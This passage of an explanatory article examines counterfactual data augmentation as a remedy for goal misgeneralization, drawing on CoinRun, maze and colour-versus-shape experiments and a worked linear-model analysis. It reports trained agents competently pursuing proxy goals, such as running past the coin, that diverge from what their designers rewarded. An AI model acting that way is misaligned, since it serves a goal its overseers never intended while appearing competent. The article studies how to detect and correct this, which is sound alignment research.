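# Counterfactual data augmentation as a remedy for goal misgeneralization

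## The problem and the proposed remedy

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue something other than what its designer intended and rewarded. Counterfactual data augmentation is a proposed remedy. The designer takes real training cases, changes one factor in each, works out the correct answer for the changed case, and trains on the changed and original cases together. Much of the research on the method concerns classifiers, programs that sort texts or images into categories. Its value for agents, which choose actions, is less settled.

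### The agent that runs past the coin

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts each level at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else gives any reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play the game by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin at random reachable spots, the agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

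A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In CoinRun, it is a neural network that turns the pixels on the screen into a move. The *training distribution* is the range of situations in training, together with how often each kind occurs. Software generates CoinRun levels at random, so the training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always in the same place relative to the wall. An *out-of-distribution test* uses situations drawn from a different distribution. The *intended goal* was to get the coin. Running to the right-hand end was a *proxy*, something that coincides with the intended goal in training but may not do so later.

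Talk of an agent's "goal" can sound like a claim about its inner life. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the term by behaviour: a model has a goal, in their sense, if what it does amounts to performing some task well, whether or not anything inside the network represents that task. Goal misgeneralization then requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and that its behaviour there fit some other goal instead. (Langosco and colleagues add a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed at all.)

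Goal misgeneralization differs from the problem of a badly chosen reward, where designers reward the wrong thing and an agent scores well while doing something nobody wanted. In CoinRun, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent receives its reward if and only if it collects the coin, so the specification is correct. An agent that runs past the coin scores badly on the same reward it was trained on. Rewriting the reward function would not help here, because it contains no mistake. A system can also have both problems at once.

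An agent whose goal misgeneralizes keeps its skills. Shah and colleagues show how this differs from a loss of capability, using a single agent whose task is to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in the right order. In training, the agent did well by following an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it lost its capability, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, even though its observations included that reward. Its competence made the outcome worse, since an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

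*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world works and one of what is rewarding. Improving the model of the world would probably fix some incompetence, but if the model of what is rewarding is biased, the agent would only pursue the wrong goal more competently. Better generalization overall therefore need not fix goal misgeneralization, and a remedy has to act on the goal.

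Recent evidence suggests that agents can behave consistently outside their training distribution, so the skilled pursuit of a wrong goal may not be rare. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Most were trained on two such objects in succession, and the rest on one. They then placed the agents in new mazes with two objects each, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first. For each agent they fitted one score per object. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, although nothing in training required consistent preferences. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. Brown and Young see a parallel with current frontier systems, which go through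 several stages of training, some of them meant to shape values. Applying the results to those systems means extrapolating from toy mazes, but the agents' consistency is what one would expect if goal misgeneralization were an ordinary outcome of training.

### What causes the reward

In CoinRun the rewards were correct, but they fitted both goals equally well, so they did not determine which one the agent learned. Shah and colleagues describe the general case, in which two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data but differ in tests. Which of them training produces depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as its random starting values. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy is easier to learn, for instance because it relies on simpler features or brings reward more often.

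The proxy in CoinRun rests on a *spurious correlation*, an association between a feature and the label or reward that need not hold outside the training data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, informally describe it as a model's dependence on some part of the input that an analyst thinks should not matter. Correlations alone cannot show which parts should matter, since the wall predicts the reward in the training levels exactly as well as the coin does. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, argue that standard statistics offers no way to make this distinction, but causal language does.

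A *causal graph* is a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. For CoinRun a small one is enough, if "reward" stands for the spot in the level that pays 10:

```
level generator → coin position → reward
level generator → wall position
```

The important assumption is that the wall does not influence where the reward lies, so no arrow runs from the wall to the reward. The two are correlated only because the generator places both. Causal researchers call such a shared cause a confounder. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) give the example of a doctor who prescribes expensive drugs to the sickest patients and cheap ones to the healthiest. Even if the drugs are equally effective, the expensive ones will look worse in the records.

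An *intervention* sets a variable by hand and thereby cuts the arrows that lead into it. The usual notation for this is *do*. Treat "next to the wall" as the same place as the wall, and let *x* be some position in the level. Then the training levels and the graph together give

- P(reward at *x* | wall at *x*) = 1
- P(reward at *x* | do(wall at *x*)) = P(reward at *x*)
- P(reward at *x* | do(coin at *x*)) = 1

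An observer who sees the wall at *x* can infer where the reward is. But moving the wall to *x* doesn't affect the reward, whereas moving the coin there also moves the reward.

An intervention concerns levels in general, whereas a *counterfactual* concerns how one existing level would have been if one thing had been different. Kaddour and colleagues set out the standard calculation in three steps: inferring the background conditions that produced the actual case, making the change, and working out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. The first step is trivial for a video game, because the software can keep the random numbers it used to build the level and rebuild it with the same platforms and enemies but a different coin position. No such record exists for a film review, so a counterfactual review relies on somebody's judgement of how the text would have read.

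### Two kinds of edit

Counterfactual data augmentation adds new cases to the training data, each made by changing one causal factor of a real case and holding the others fixed. The changed factor can be the one that matters or one that does not.

A *label-changing edit* makes a minimal change to the feature that matters and changes the correct label or action to match. In CoinRun, the designer could move the coin from the wall to a ledge halfway through the level. The wall, platforms and enemies stay where they are, but the correct action is now to go to the ledge. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to reverse the verdicts of film reviews while keeping the reviews coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to one of the "wildest", and the rating from 3 stars to 8.

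Any feature that merely accompanies the label is the same in both versions, but the labels differ, so a classifier that relies only on such features will give both versions the same label and get one wrong. Kaushik and colleagues saw this in a simple word-counting classifier. Trained on the original reviews, it treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of complaint. The workers had no reason to change these words when they reversed a verdict, so in the combined data the words appeared with both labels and no longer predicted either.

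A *label-preserving edit* changes a feature that should not matter and keeps the correct label or action. In CoinRun, the designer could leave the coin in place and extend the level so that the wall is well beyond the coin. Going to the coin would still be correct. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) gives a text example from the task of predicting whether a review is helpful, where the edit changes a review's tone from positive to negative and keeps the label "helpful".

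Papers differ on whether the term covers edits that keep the label, which can mislead a reader who compares their results. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses it only for minimal edits that flip the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025), a paper on images, uses "counterfactual" only for edits that remove the object and so change the label, and calls edits that remove the background and keep the label "factual". *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), uses one name for both kinds of edit, as does the definition above.

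Counterfactual examples are easier to label in reinforcement learning than in text classification. After a text edit, a person or another model has to decide which label is now correct. In a simulator, the reward function supplies the correct reward automatically, since it gives the agent 10 for reaching the coin wherever the coin is placed.

### What sets the method apart

Ordinary data augmentation also alters training cases, for example by rotating or cropping images, but without a particular view about what causes the label. Recolouring the background of every CoinRun level would produce many new levels, all with the coin by the wall. Mirroring them would break the link between the coin and the right-hand side, but the coin would still be next to a wall. The boundary between ordinary and counterfactual augmentation is not sharp, however. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*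 (2020) shows that ordinary transformations can stand in for an intervention if the designer uses prior knowledge to pick ones that leave the target and its effects unchanged. Whether an augmentation is counterfactual depends more on the causal knowledge used to choose it than on the operation itself.

Another option is to reweight the existing data. If *y* is the label and *c* the accompanying feature, each case receives the weight P(*y*)P(*c*)/P(*y*, *c*), which gives rare combinations more weight so that the label and feature look independent. For example, if 1,000 reviews divide evenly into good and bad, and 475 of the good ones but only 25 of the bad ones mention food, the 50 reviews that go against the pattern each get a weight of 0.25/0.025 = 10, and the other 950 a weight of about 0.53. Those 50 reviews then carry half the total weight, so any oddity among them can strongly affect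 training. This would not matter with unlimited data. The method cannot help in CoinRun, because no training level had the coin away from the wall and reweighting cannot add missing examples.

In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) compared these options on restaurant reviews. They selected the data so that a review's rating correlated at 0.72 with whether it mentioned food, and measured how accurately classifiers predicted the rating.

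| Training data | Accuracy with the spurious correlation | Accuracy on the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64% | 85% |
| Reweighted | 68% | 84% |
| Plus extra examples from a language model, without causal guidance | 62% | 80% |
| Plus counterfactual rewrites from a language model | 75% | 84% |

To create the counterfactual rewrites, the researchers matched each review with similar ones that differed in whether they mentioned food, then had the language model rewrite the original in the style of those matches. The rewrites improved substantially on reweighting, while the unguided examples did some harm. However, the results come from one small dataset, and the researchers knew which correlation to target because they had introduced it.

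Collecting more data of the same kind can help, but not if the data never separate the two features. Kaushik and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence (the premise) supports or contradicts another (the hypothesis). After training on 500,000 original pairs, BERT correctly classified 54.3% of the pairs with an edited premise, compared with 64.6% after training on only 8,300 pairs that included edited ones. The larger dataset gave better results on pairs with an edited hypothesis (74.3% against 69.6%) and on unedited pairs (90.4% against 73.5%). The test also favoured the edited training data, since the same kind of editing produced the edited pairs in both. The extra original pairs therefore had some benefit, but a million more CoinRun levels with the coin by the wall would still not determine which of the two the agent learns to pursue.

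### A hundred mazes

A small calculation shows why the remedy is plausible for agents. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner during training. Suppose there are 100 such mazes, reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, and time doesn't matter. If the cheese is always in the corner, going to the cheese and going to the corner both earn a total of 100, so a training algorithm that uses only reward cannot distinguish the two policies. If the cheese is moved in just one maze, going to the cheese still earns 100 but going to the corner earns 99.

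The changed maze is a *distinguishing case*, a situation in which pursuing the proxy scores worse than pursuing the intended goal. Moving the cheese does not always create one. If the new spot lies on the only route to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner collects the cheese on its way, and the two policies score the same again.

Even a true distinguishing case may have little effect on training. The average reward per maze is 1.00 for one policy and 0.99 for the other, and training rarely finds the exact best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming that training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within some tolerance of the best. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

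Shah and colleagues describe a roughly similar case in a grid game where apples gave reward, while shields gave none but protected the agent from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. The training rewards contained evidence that shields are worthless in themselves, but it was too weak to correct the behaviour. Training on 100-step episodes, which included some stretches without monsters, did correct it. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels.

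The idea is sound in principle, but whether it works is an empirical question. Answering it requires observing what an agent does when the goal and the proxy conflict, because pursuing either one earns the same score on ordinary training levels. Results from text give some reason for caution, since Joshi and He describe the record of label-changing edits on out-of-distribution tests as mixed.

A designer who moves the coin must already suspect that its position is the problem, and such suspicions can be wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents generally followed shape instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that the designer knows the proxy, but they assume that the agent can train in levels that distinguish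 the goal from the proxy, and that the reward stays correct in those levels.

Augmenting text is more demanding, because someone has to decide what it means to hold everything else fixed. The survey by Feder and colleagues gives the example of rewriting an American text in British English. "Colors" must become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether one thinks an author's country influences only the spelling or also the subject matter.

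## Testing which goal an agent has learned

Ordinary training levels reward the goal and the proxy alike, so a designer needs a separate test of what the agent has learned, both to detect a problem before augmenting and to check afterwards whether the new levels fixed it. No standard test exists. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies a language model navigating a grid, notes that there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems". However, the experiments with games and mazes have much in common.

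### The basic test

The designer builds levels in which the goal and the proxy conflict, and keeps them out of training. The agent then gets two scores on these levels, one for pursuing the goal and one for pursuing the proxy. Both scores are needed because an agent can score low on the goal simply by getting lost, without pursuing the proxy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote a second reward function for the proxy goal and used it only for scoring. In the cheese maze, this function gives a reward of 1 the first time the mouse reaches the top-left corner. They tested each agent on 256 levels with the cheese placed at random. Where agents did badly at reaching the cheese, they did well at reaching the corner, so they could still navigate the mazes.

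Some proxies are harder to score. In another of their mazes, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and only chests give reward. Keys are scarce in most training levels and plentiful in the test levels. The suspected proxy is collecting keys for their own sake, but the mouse also needs keys for the intended goal, so picking one up doesn't show which goal it has learned. The researchers reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. The test levels have at most three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys is probably collecting more than it needs.

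Tests must also check that the agent can still do the ordinary task. Nearly all the agents in this study could, except those trained only on levels with many keys and few chests, which did worse when keys were scarce. Testing only on the new kind of level would have missed this.

Even a perfect agent may score below 100%, because the software placed walls at random and cut the cheese off from the mouse in some test levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore took the scores of agents trained entirely on the new kind of level as the practical ceiling. They also tested agents on 122 levels with identical walls and starting points but a different cheese position in each. A designer would make the same edits for augmentation. Maps of the results showed "blind spots", cheese positions where agents trained with some of the methods failed. The maps cover only one agent per training set-up, so it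 is unclear whether a retrained agent would have the same blind spots.

### The invisible coin

An agent can collect a coin without pursuing it if the coin lies on its way to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would run into a coin it could not see. This is the rate at which an agent that ignores the coin would still collect it, and only a higher rate is evidence that an agent is pursuing the coin.

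The comparison slightly changes the usual account of CoinRun. Even the agents trained only with the coin by the wall missed it less often than the baseline predicts. They generally ran past the coin, but seeing it seems to have somewhat affected where they went.

An agent can often reach an object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, placed a yellow line and an invisible object in a five-by-five maze. An agent heading for the line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore treated an 80% rate of reaching one object first as a full preference for it, although without this baseline it would look like a moderate preference.

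Reaching one of the objects showed little about an agent's skill, because even an agent moving at random usually did so before time ran out. The number of steps it took was more informative, at about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason for using a baseline. Its measure is based on how much better a supposed goal predicts an agent's actions than random choice would. In a small grid, optimal policies scored lower as the target grew from one square to up to four. When many policies do well at a goal, success is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing it. The most informative CoinRun levels are therefore those with the coin well off the route to the wall.

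### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues also formally define goal misgeneralization, building on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two ways of explaining what a system does. One treats the system as an *agent* and describes it by the reward it tries to maximize. The other treats it as a *device* and describes it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Any system can be described either way, so the useful comparison is how well each description accounts for the behaviour.

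Let τ be a *trajectory*, the record of one run. The definition uses two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)
- p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

In the first line, R is a reward function representing a possible goal, and η_agt(R) is its prior, or how plausible that goal was before anyone watched the system. p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would produce the trajectory τ. Because the goal is unknown, the formula averages this probability over all candidate goals, weighted by their priors, to give the *agent mixture*. The *device mixture* in the second line is the same kind of average over every possible rule d.

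Under this definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new environment, its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its runs. Such a policy fails at the intended task, but assuming that it pursues some goal explains its behaviour better than assuming that it follows an unoptimized rule. Bayes' rule then gives the most likely goals, since the probability of R given the trajectory is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

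Some rule will fit any run in hindsight, but a device mixture has to spread its probability over far more possibilities than an agent mixture does, so it does not always fit better. In the grid that Orseau and colleagues used, there were about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules and only four goals, each a coloured balloon. When a system went straight to one balloon, the agent mixture gave its path a probability about 900 times higher than the device mixture did. The device mixture fitted far better when a system ran in circles, and both fitted random movement badly.

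Langosco and colleagues checked their definition in a 20-by-20 grid. They scripted four kinds of behaviour instead of training agents, and calculated both mixtures for each. In the table, a lower number in the middle columns means a better fit, and the last column gives the probability that the system is an agent if both explanations start out equally likely.

| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
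|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from a new starting point unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row shows goal misgeneralization and the third shows a loss of capability. The mixtures clearly distinguish these two, but only the low reward distinguishes the second row from the fourth, where the agent pursues the right goal.

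This validation is fairly modest. The scripts were designed to be clear cases, and the list of candidate goals covered every accessible square of the grid, so it was certain to include the wrong goal. Real testers have no such list, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure can be misleadingly low when an agent pursues something that nobody thought to measure. The same would apply here. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and they did not attempt it for CoinRun.

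*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises the philosophical objection that whether a system counts as meaningfully goal-directed nearly always depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be described as having the goal of doing so. Orseau and colleagues accept much of this and call their probability subjective. The objection matters less to a designer than it might appear to, because two testers with different priors may disagree about whether the mouse is really an agent but can still agree that it went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

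### What a single test can miss

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

The agent seems to have learned colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek got a more specific result by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. The researchers trained 100 agents in the same way except for the *random seed*, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting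 values. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when choosing between the yellow gem and a green line, many went for the line and others for the gem.

A tester who used only the green line could have concluded that many of the agents cared about shape. The researchers' explanation is that those agents had learned to find the line through the green grid. This is probably only part of the reason. If it were the full reason, an agent's choice between a green and a red line should closely predict its choice between the gem and the red line, but it accounted for only 56% of the variation.

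The original test also had a flaw that a person watching the game could not see. The software shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects to prevent this. Most agents still preferred the gem to the red line, as in the original test, but no one could have known this from the 89% figure alone.

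Behaviour is also only part of what an agent learns. The CoinRun agents have an *actor*, the policy that picks moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's moves become more likely. Langosco and colleagues examined the two separately. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference, so the critic appeared to assign value to the wall at the end of the level.

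The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had learned the same proxy as the critic, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before it. The actor's proxy was moving right, and moving the coin could not have revealed the difference from the critic's proxy, since both take the agent to the same end of the level.

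A possible explanation comes from *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025), which found that actors and critics with separate networks specialize in different information. In the family of games that includes CoinRun, separating the two reduced the information about which training level the agent was in by 20% in the actor's network and increased it by 35% in the critic's. This explanation is tentative because the study was not about proxies, and Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic shared most of a network. Either way, if training is going to continue, the critic needs testing too, because its estimates will keep shaping the actor.

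### A checklist for augmentation experiments

These results suggest four precautions for anyone who wants to know whether augmentation has changed an agent's goal.

1. Test proxies that the augmentation did not target. Suppose a designer believes that the CoinRun agent is drawn to walls, and adds levels with an extra wall halfway along and the coin still at the far end. An agent that simply moves right will climb over the extra wall and collect the coin. It will pass any test made of similar levels, and still run past a coin that is off its route.

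2. Train several agents with different seeds and look at each one. More trials with a single agent give a more precise result about that agent only. Among 512 agents that differed only in their seeds, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one agent in 500 is unusual in some way, a study with eight seeds has less than a 2% chance of including one, so several seeds can show ordinary variation but not rare failures.

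3. Give the control group as much training as the augmented group, using ordinary levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training slightly improved goal generalization in one of their mazes without any change in the mix of levels. They kept the number of steps used to update the policy the same for all methods. Their more elaborate methods still took about twice as long to run, because choosing the levels required extra play, so a study should state which quantity it has matched.

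4. Score the goal and the proxy separately, and allow for a third outcome in which the agent reaches neither, as Brown and Young did in their pairwise preference tests. An agent that has stopped pursuing the proxy has not necessarily started pursuing the goal. (Language models allow a further check, since their written reasoning can disagree with the answer they choose.)

An example with invented counts shows why the last precaution matters. Suppose a designer tests four CoinRun agents, the original and three from different attempts at augmentation, on the same 1,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The designer then repeats the test with the coin invisible.

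| Agent | Got the coin | Missed it and reached the end | Neither | Hit the coin when invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 | 560 | 200 | 240 |
| Augmented, A | 285 | 665 | 50 | 285 |
| Augmented, B | 290 | 160 | 550 | 290 |
| Augmented, C | 880 | 70 | 50 | 300 |

Agent A's success rate rose from 24% to 28.5%, a difference that would pass a conventional significance test with 1,000 levels per agent, but its goal has not changed. It hits just as many coins when it cannot see them. It has become better at surviving, so it gets further through each level and runs into more coins by accident.

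Agent B mostly wanders until time runs out, and seeing the coin makes no difference to it either. Yet it looks even better than agent A if the designer reports only that it collects more coins and that 71% fewer runs end in the proxy. Only agent C collects many more coins when it can see them.

The designer has to repeat the invisible-coin test for every agent. If the designer compared agent A with the original agent's baseline of 240, agent A's 45 extra coins would look like evidence of a new goal.

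## How added counterfactuals change what is learned: a worked example

Joshi and He analyse a model small enough to solve by hand and give general formulas for it. The model shows how edited cases change what a classifier learns, how many are needed, and how the method can backfire. The weights and accuracies below are new calculations that apply their formulas to the simplest cases, assuming unlimited data.

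### One robust and one spurious feature

The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each case has a robust feature *r*, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and a spurious feature *s*, whose relation to the label may change after training. In the training data,

```
r = y + noise
s = y + noise
```

where the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The features look exactly alike in training, as the coin and the wall do in CoinRun.

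A linear classifier computes the score w_r·r + w_s·s and predicts +1 if the score is positive. Least squares picks the weights that minimize the average squared difference between the score and the label. Writing E for an average over the training data, those weights satisfy

- E[r²]·w_r + E[rs]·w_s = E[ry]
- E[rs]·w_r + E[s²]·w_s = E[sy]

Here E[r²] and E[s²] are both 2 (1 from the label and 1 from the noise), and the other averages are all 1. The equations become 2w_r + w_s = 1 and w_r + 2w_s = 1, so both weights are 1/3.

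When the label is +1, the score averages 2/3 with a standard deviation of √2/3. The classifier is right whenever the score is positive, which happens with probability Φ(√2), or 92%, where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the spurious feature reverses after training, so that s = −y + noise, the two features cancel on average and accuracy drops to 50%.

Joshi and He's optimal edit subtracts 2y from the robust feature, moving it to where it would typically be for the other label, and flips the label. A case with r = 1.3, s = 0.6 and label +1 becomes one with r = −0.7, s = 0.6 and label −1, so the spurious feature now points to the wrong label.

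If every original case gets one such edit, *s* agrees with the label on average in half the data and disagrees in the other half. E[sy] and E[rs] both fall to 0, while E[ry] is still 1. The equations reduce to 2w_r = 1 and 2w_s = 0, so the weights are (1/2, 0). Accuracy is now Φ(1), or 84%, whether or not the spurious feature reverses.

Augmentation lowers accuracy in the training conditions from 92% to 84%, because the classifier no longer uses the spurious feature, which carried real information there. If the correlation reverses in more than about 19% of cases after training, the augmented classifier is more accurate overall. A designer who looks only at ordinary test data will see the drop in accuracy but not the improvement on cases where the correlation reverses.

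### How many edits it takes

Let *q* be the share of edited cases in the combined data, and let c = 1 − 2q, which is the value of E[sy] that remains. The equations become 2w_r + c·w_s = 1 and c·w_r + 2w_s = c, with the solution

- w_r = (2 − c²)/(4 − c²)
- w_s = c/(4 − c²)

| Edited share of the data | w_r | w_s | Accuracy in training conditions | Accuracy when *s* reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
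| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 92% | 50% |
| 2% | 0.35 | 0.31 | 92% | 53% |
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.13 | 89% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

A 2% dose has almost no effect here. A 25% dose achieves nearly three quarters of the possible improvement under reversal, with less than half the accuracy loss on unreversed data. Above 50%, *s* becomes a spurious feature with the opposite sign. With three edits for every original, its weight is −0.13, and the two accuracies are those of the 25% row, swapped.

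The edits must also leave the spurious feature unchanged. Suppose half the data are edited, but one edit in five also changes the spurious feature to match the new label. Then *c* is 0.2 instead of 0, the model again puts some weight on *s*, and accuracy under reversal is 81%. If every edit did this, the edited cases would not help, because they would be indistinguishable from new ordinary ones.

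### When a small dose is enough

The 2% row looks discouraging beside CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement from the same percentage of levels. One relevant difference is noise. If the noise in the robust feature has variance *v* instead of 1, the ratio of the two weights is

- w_s / w_r = v·c / (2 − c²)

The classifier therefore relies on the spurious feature only if both the robust feature is noisy and some of the correlation remains. Cutting *v* to 0.25 raises accuracy under reversal from 50% to 91% without any edits. With *v* at 0, the classifier gives the spurious feature no weight at any dose, because it adds no information.

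In CoinRun, neither feature is noisy during training, which corresponds to r = s = y in the linear model. Without edits, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, including (0, 1), which ignores the robust feature. With any share of edits above zero and below 100%, only (1, 0) fits. Here the edits only have to rule out the other perfect fits, whereas with a noisy robust feature they have to outweigh useful evidence from the other feature. The augmentation leaves accuracy in the training conditions at 100%.

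This makes small doses look better than they are in practice, for at least three reasons.

A network has to learn its features, and the features it learns are imprecise even when the input is exact. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied a similar linear model in which the robust feature causes the label. Least squares gave the spurious feature no weight when the robust feature was measured exactly, and more weight as measurement noise grew. They argue that the imperfect features a deep network learns from limited data have much the same effect as measurement noise. A half-trained CoinRun agent, for example, may represent the coin's position only roughly.

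Penalties on large weights, often used to prevent overfitting, also bring the spurious feature back. Adding a penalty of λ(w_r² + w_s²) to the squared error changes the *v* in the numerator above to v + λ, which pushes weight onto *s* even if *r* is exact. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a more general version for data with many features. They also show that, under certain conditions, the penalty that minimizes error on ordinary test data lies in a range where a larger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning for ordinary performance can thus work against the edits. Removing the penalty might not help, since they found that one type of model with far more parameters than training cases behaves like a penalized regression even without an added penalty.

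Training also stops at some point, possibly before the model has dropped the spurious feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyzed a linear classifier with an exact robust feature and a spurious one that agrees with the label in a share *p* of cases. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, would eventually stop using the spurious feature at any *p* below 1. But its early steps increase the spurious weight in proportion to 2p − 1 (the same quantity as *c*), and the later corrections get smaller as the fit improves. After training time *t*, the spurious feature's contribution relative to the robust one's is at most on the order of ln(p/(1 − p))/ln *t*. The numerator is about 3.9 when 2% of cases go against the correlation, 1.1 when 25% do, and 0 when half do. Because ln *t* grows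 so slowly, a larger dose of counterfactuals can reduce this bound more than a great deal of extra training would.

Researchers tested how neural networks are affected by the proportion of training images in which a spurious feature agrees with the label. They started with images in which the two agreed half the time, then copied the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies contained no new information, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature.

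### Editing only one of two robust features

So far the edit has changed everything that should determine the label. Joshi and He's main worry is an *incomplete edit*, which changes some robust features and leaves others unchanged. In their example, a sentence describes two children eating pizza. If people always reverse the meaning by changing "eating" to "drinking", a classifier can learn to rely only on verbs, and will miss the difference when someone changes "two children" to "three children".

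Suppose a model predicts a label from two robust features and one spurious feature, each equal to the label plus noise of variance 1. Without edits, least squares gives each feature a weight of 1/4. Adding one copy of each original case, with the label flipped and only the first robust feature edited to match, changes the weights to (1/2, 0, 0). The second robust feature stays the same when the label flips, so in the combined data it is uncorrelated with the label, like the spurious feature, and also gets zero weight. Editing both robust features gives (1/3, 1/3, 0).

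| After training, the spurious feature ... | No edits | One robust feature edited | Both edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| still agrees with the label | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| is pure noise | 88% | 84% | 92% |
| reverses | 72% | 84% | 92% |

The incomplete edit is much better than no edit if the correlation reverses, but worse than no edit if the correlation disappears. An experimenter could therefore reach either conclusion about the same edits, depending on which out-of-distribution test they chose.

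Joshi and He's Proposition 1 states a condition under which incomplete edits do harm. It assumes that

- the original cases follow the model above, with any number of robust and spurious features and noise of variance 1
- the robust features are independent of one another once the label is known
- the squared averages of the robust features, measured on cases labelled +1, add up to 1, and so do those of the spurious features
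- the spurious features are pure noise in the test.

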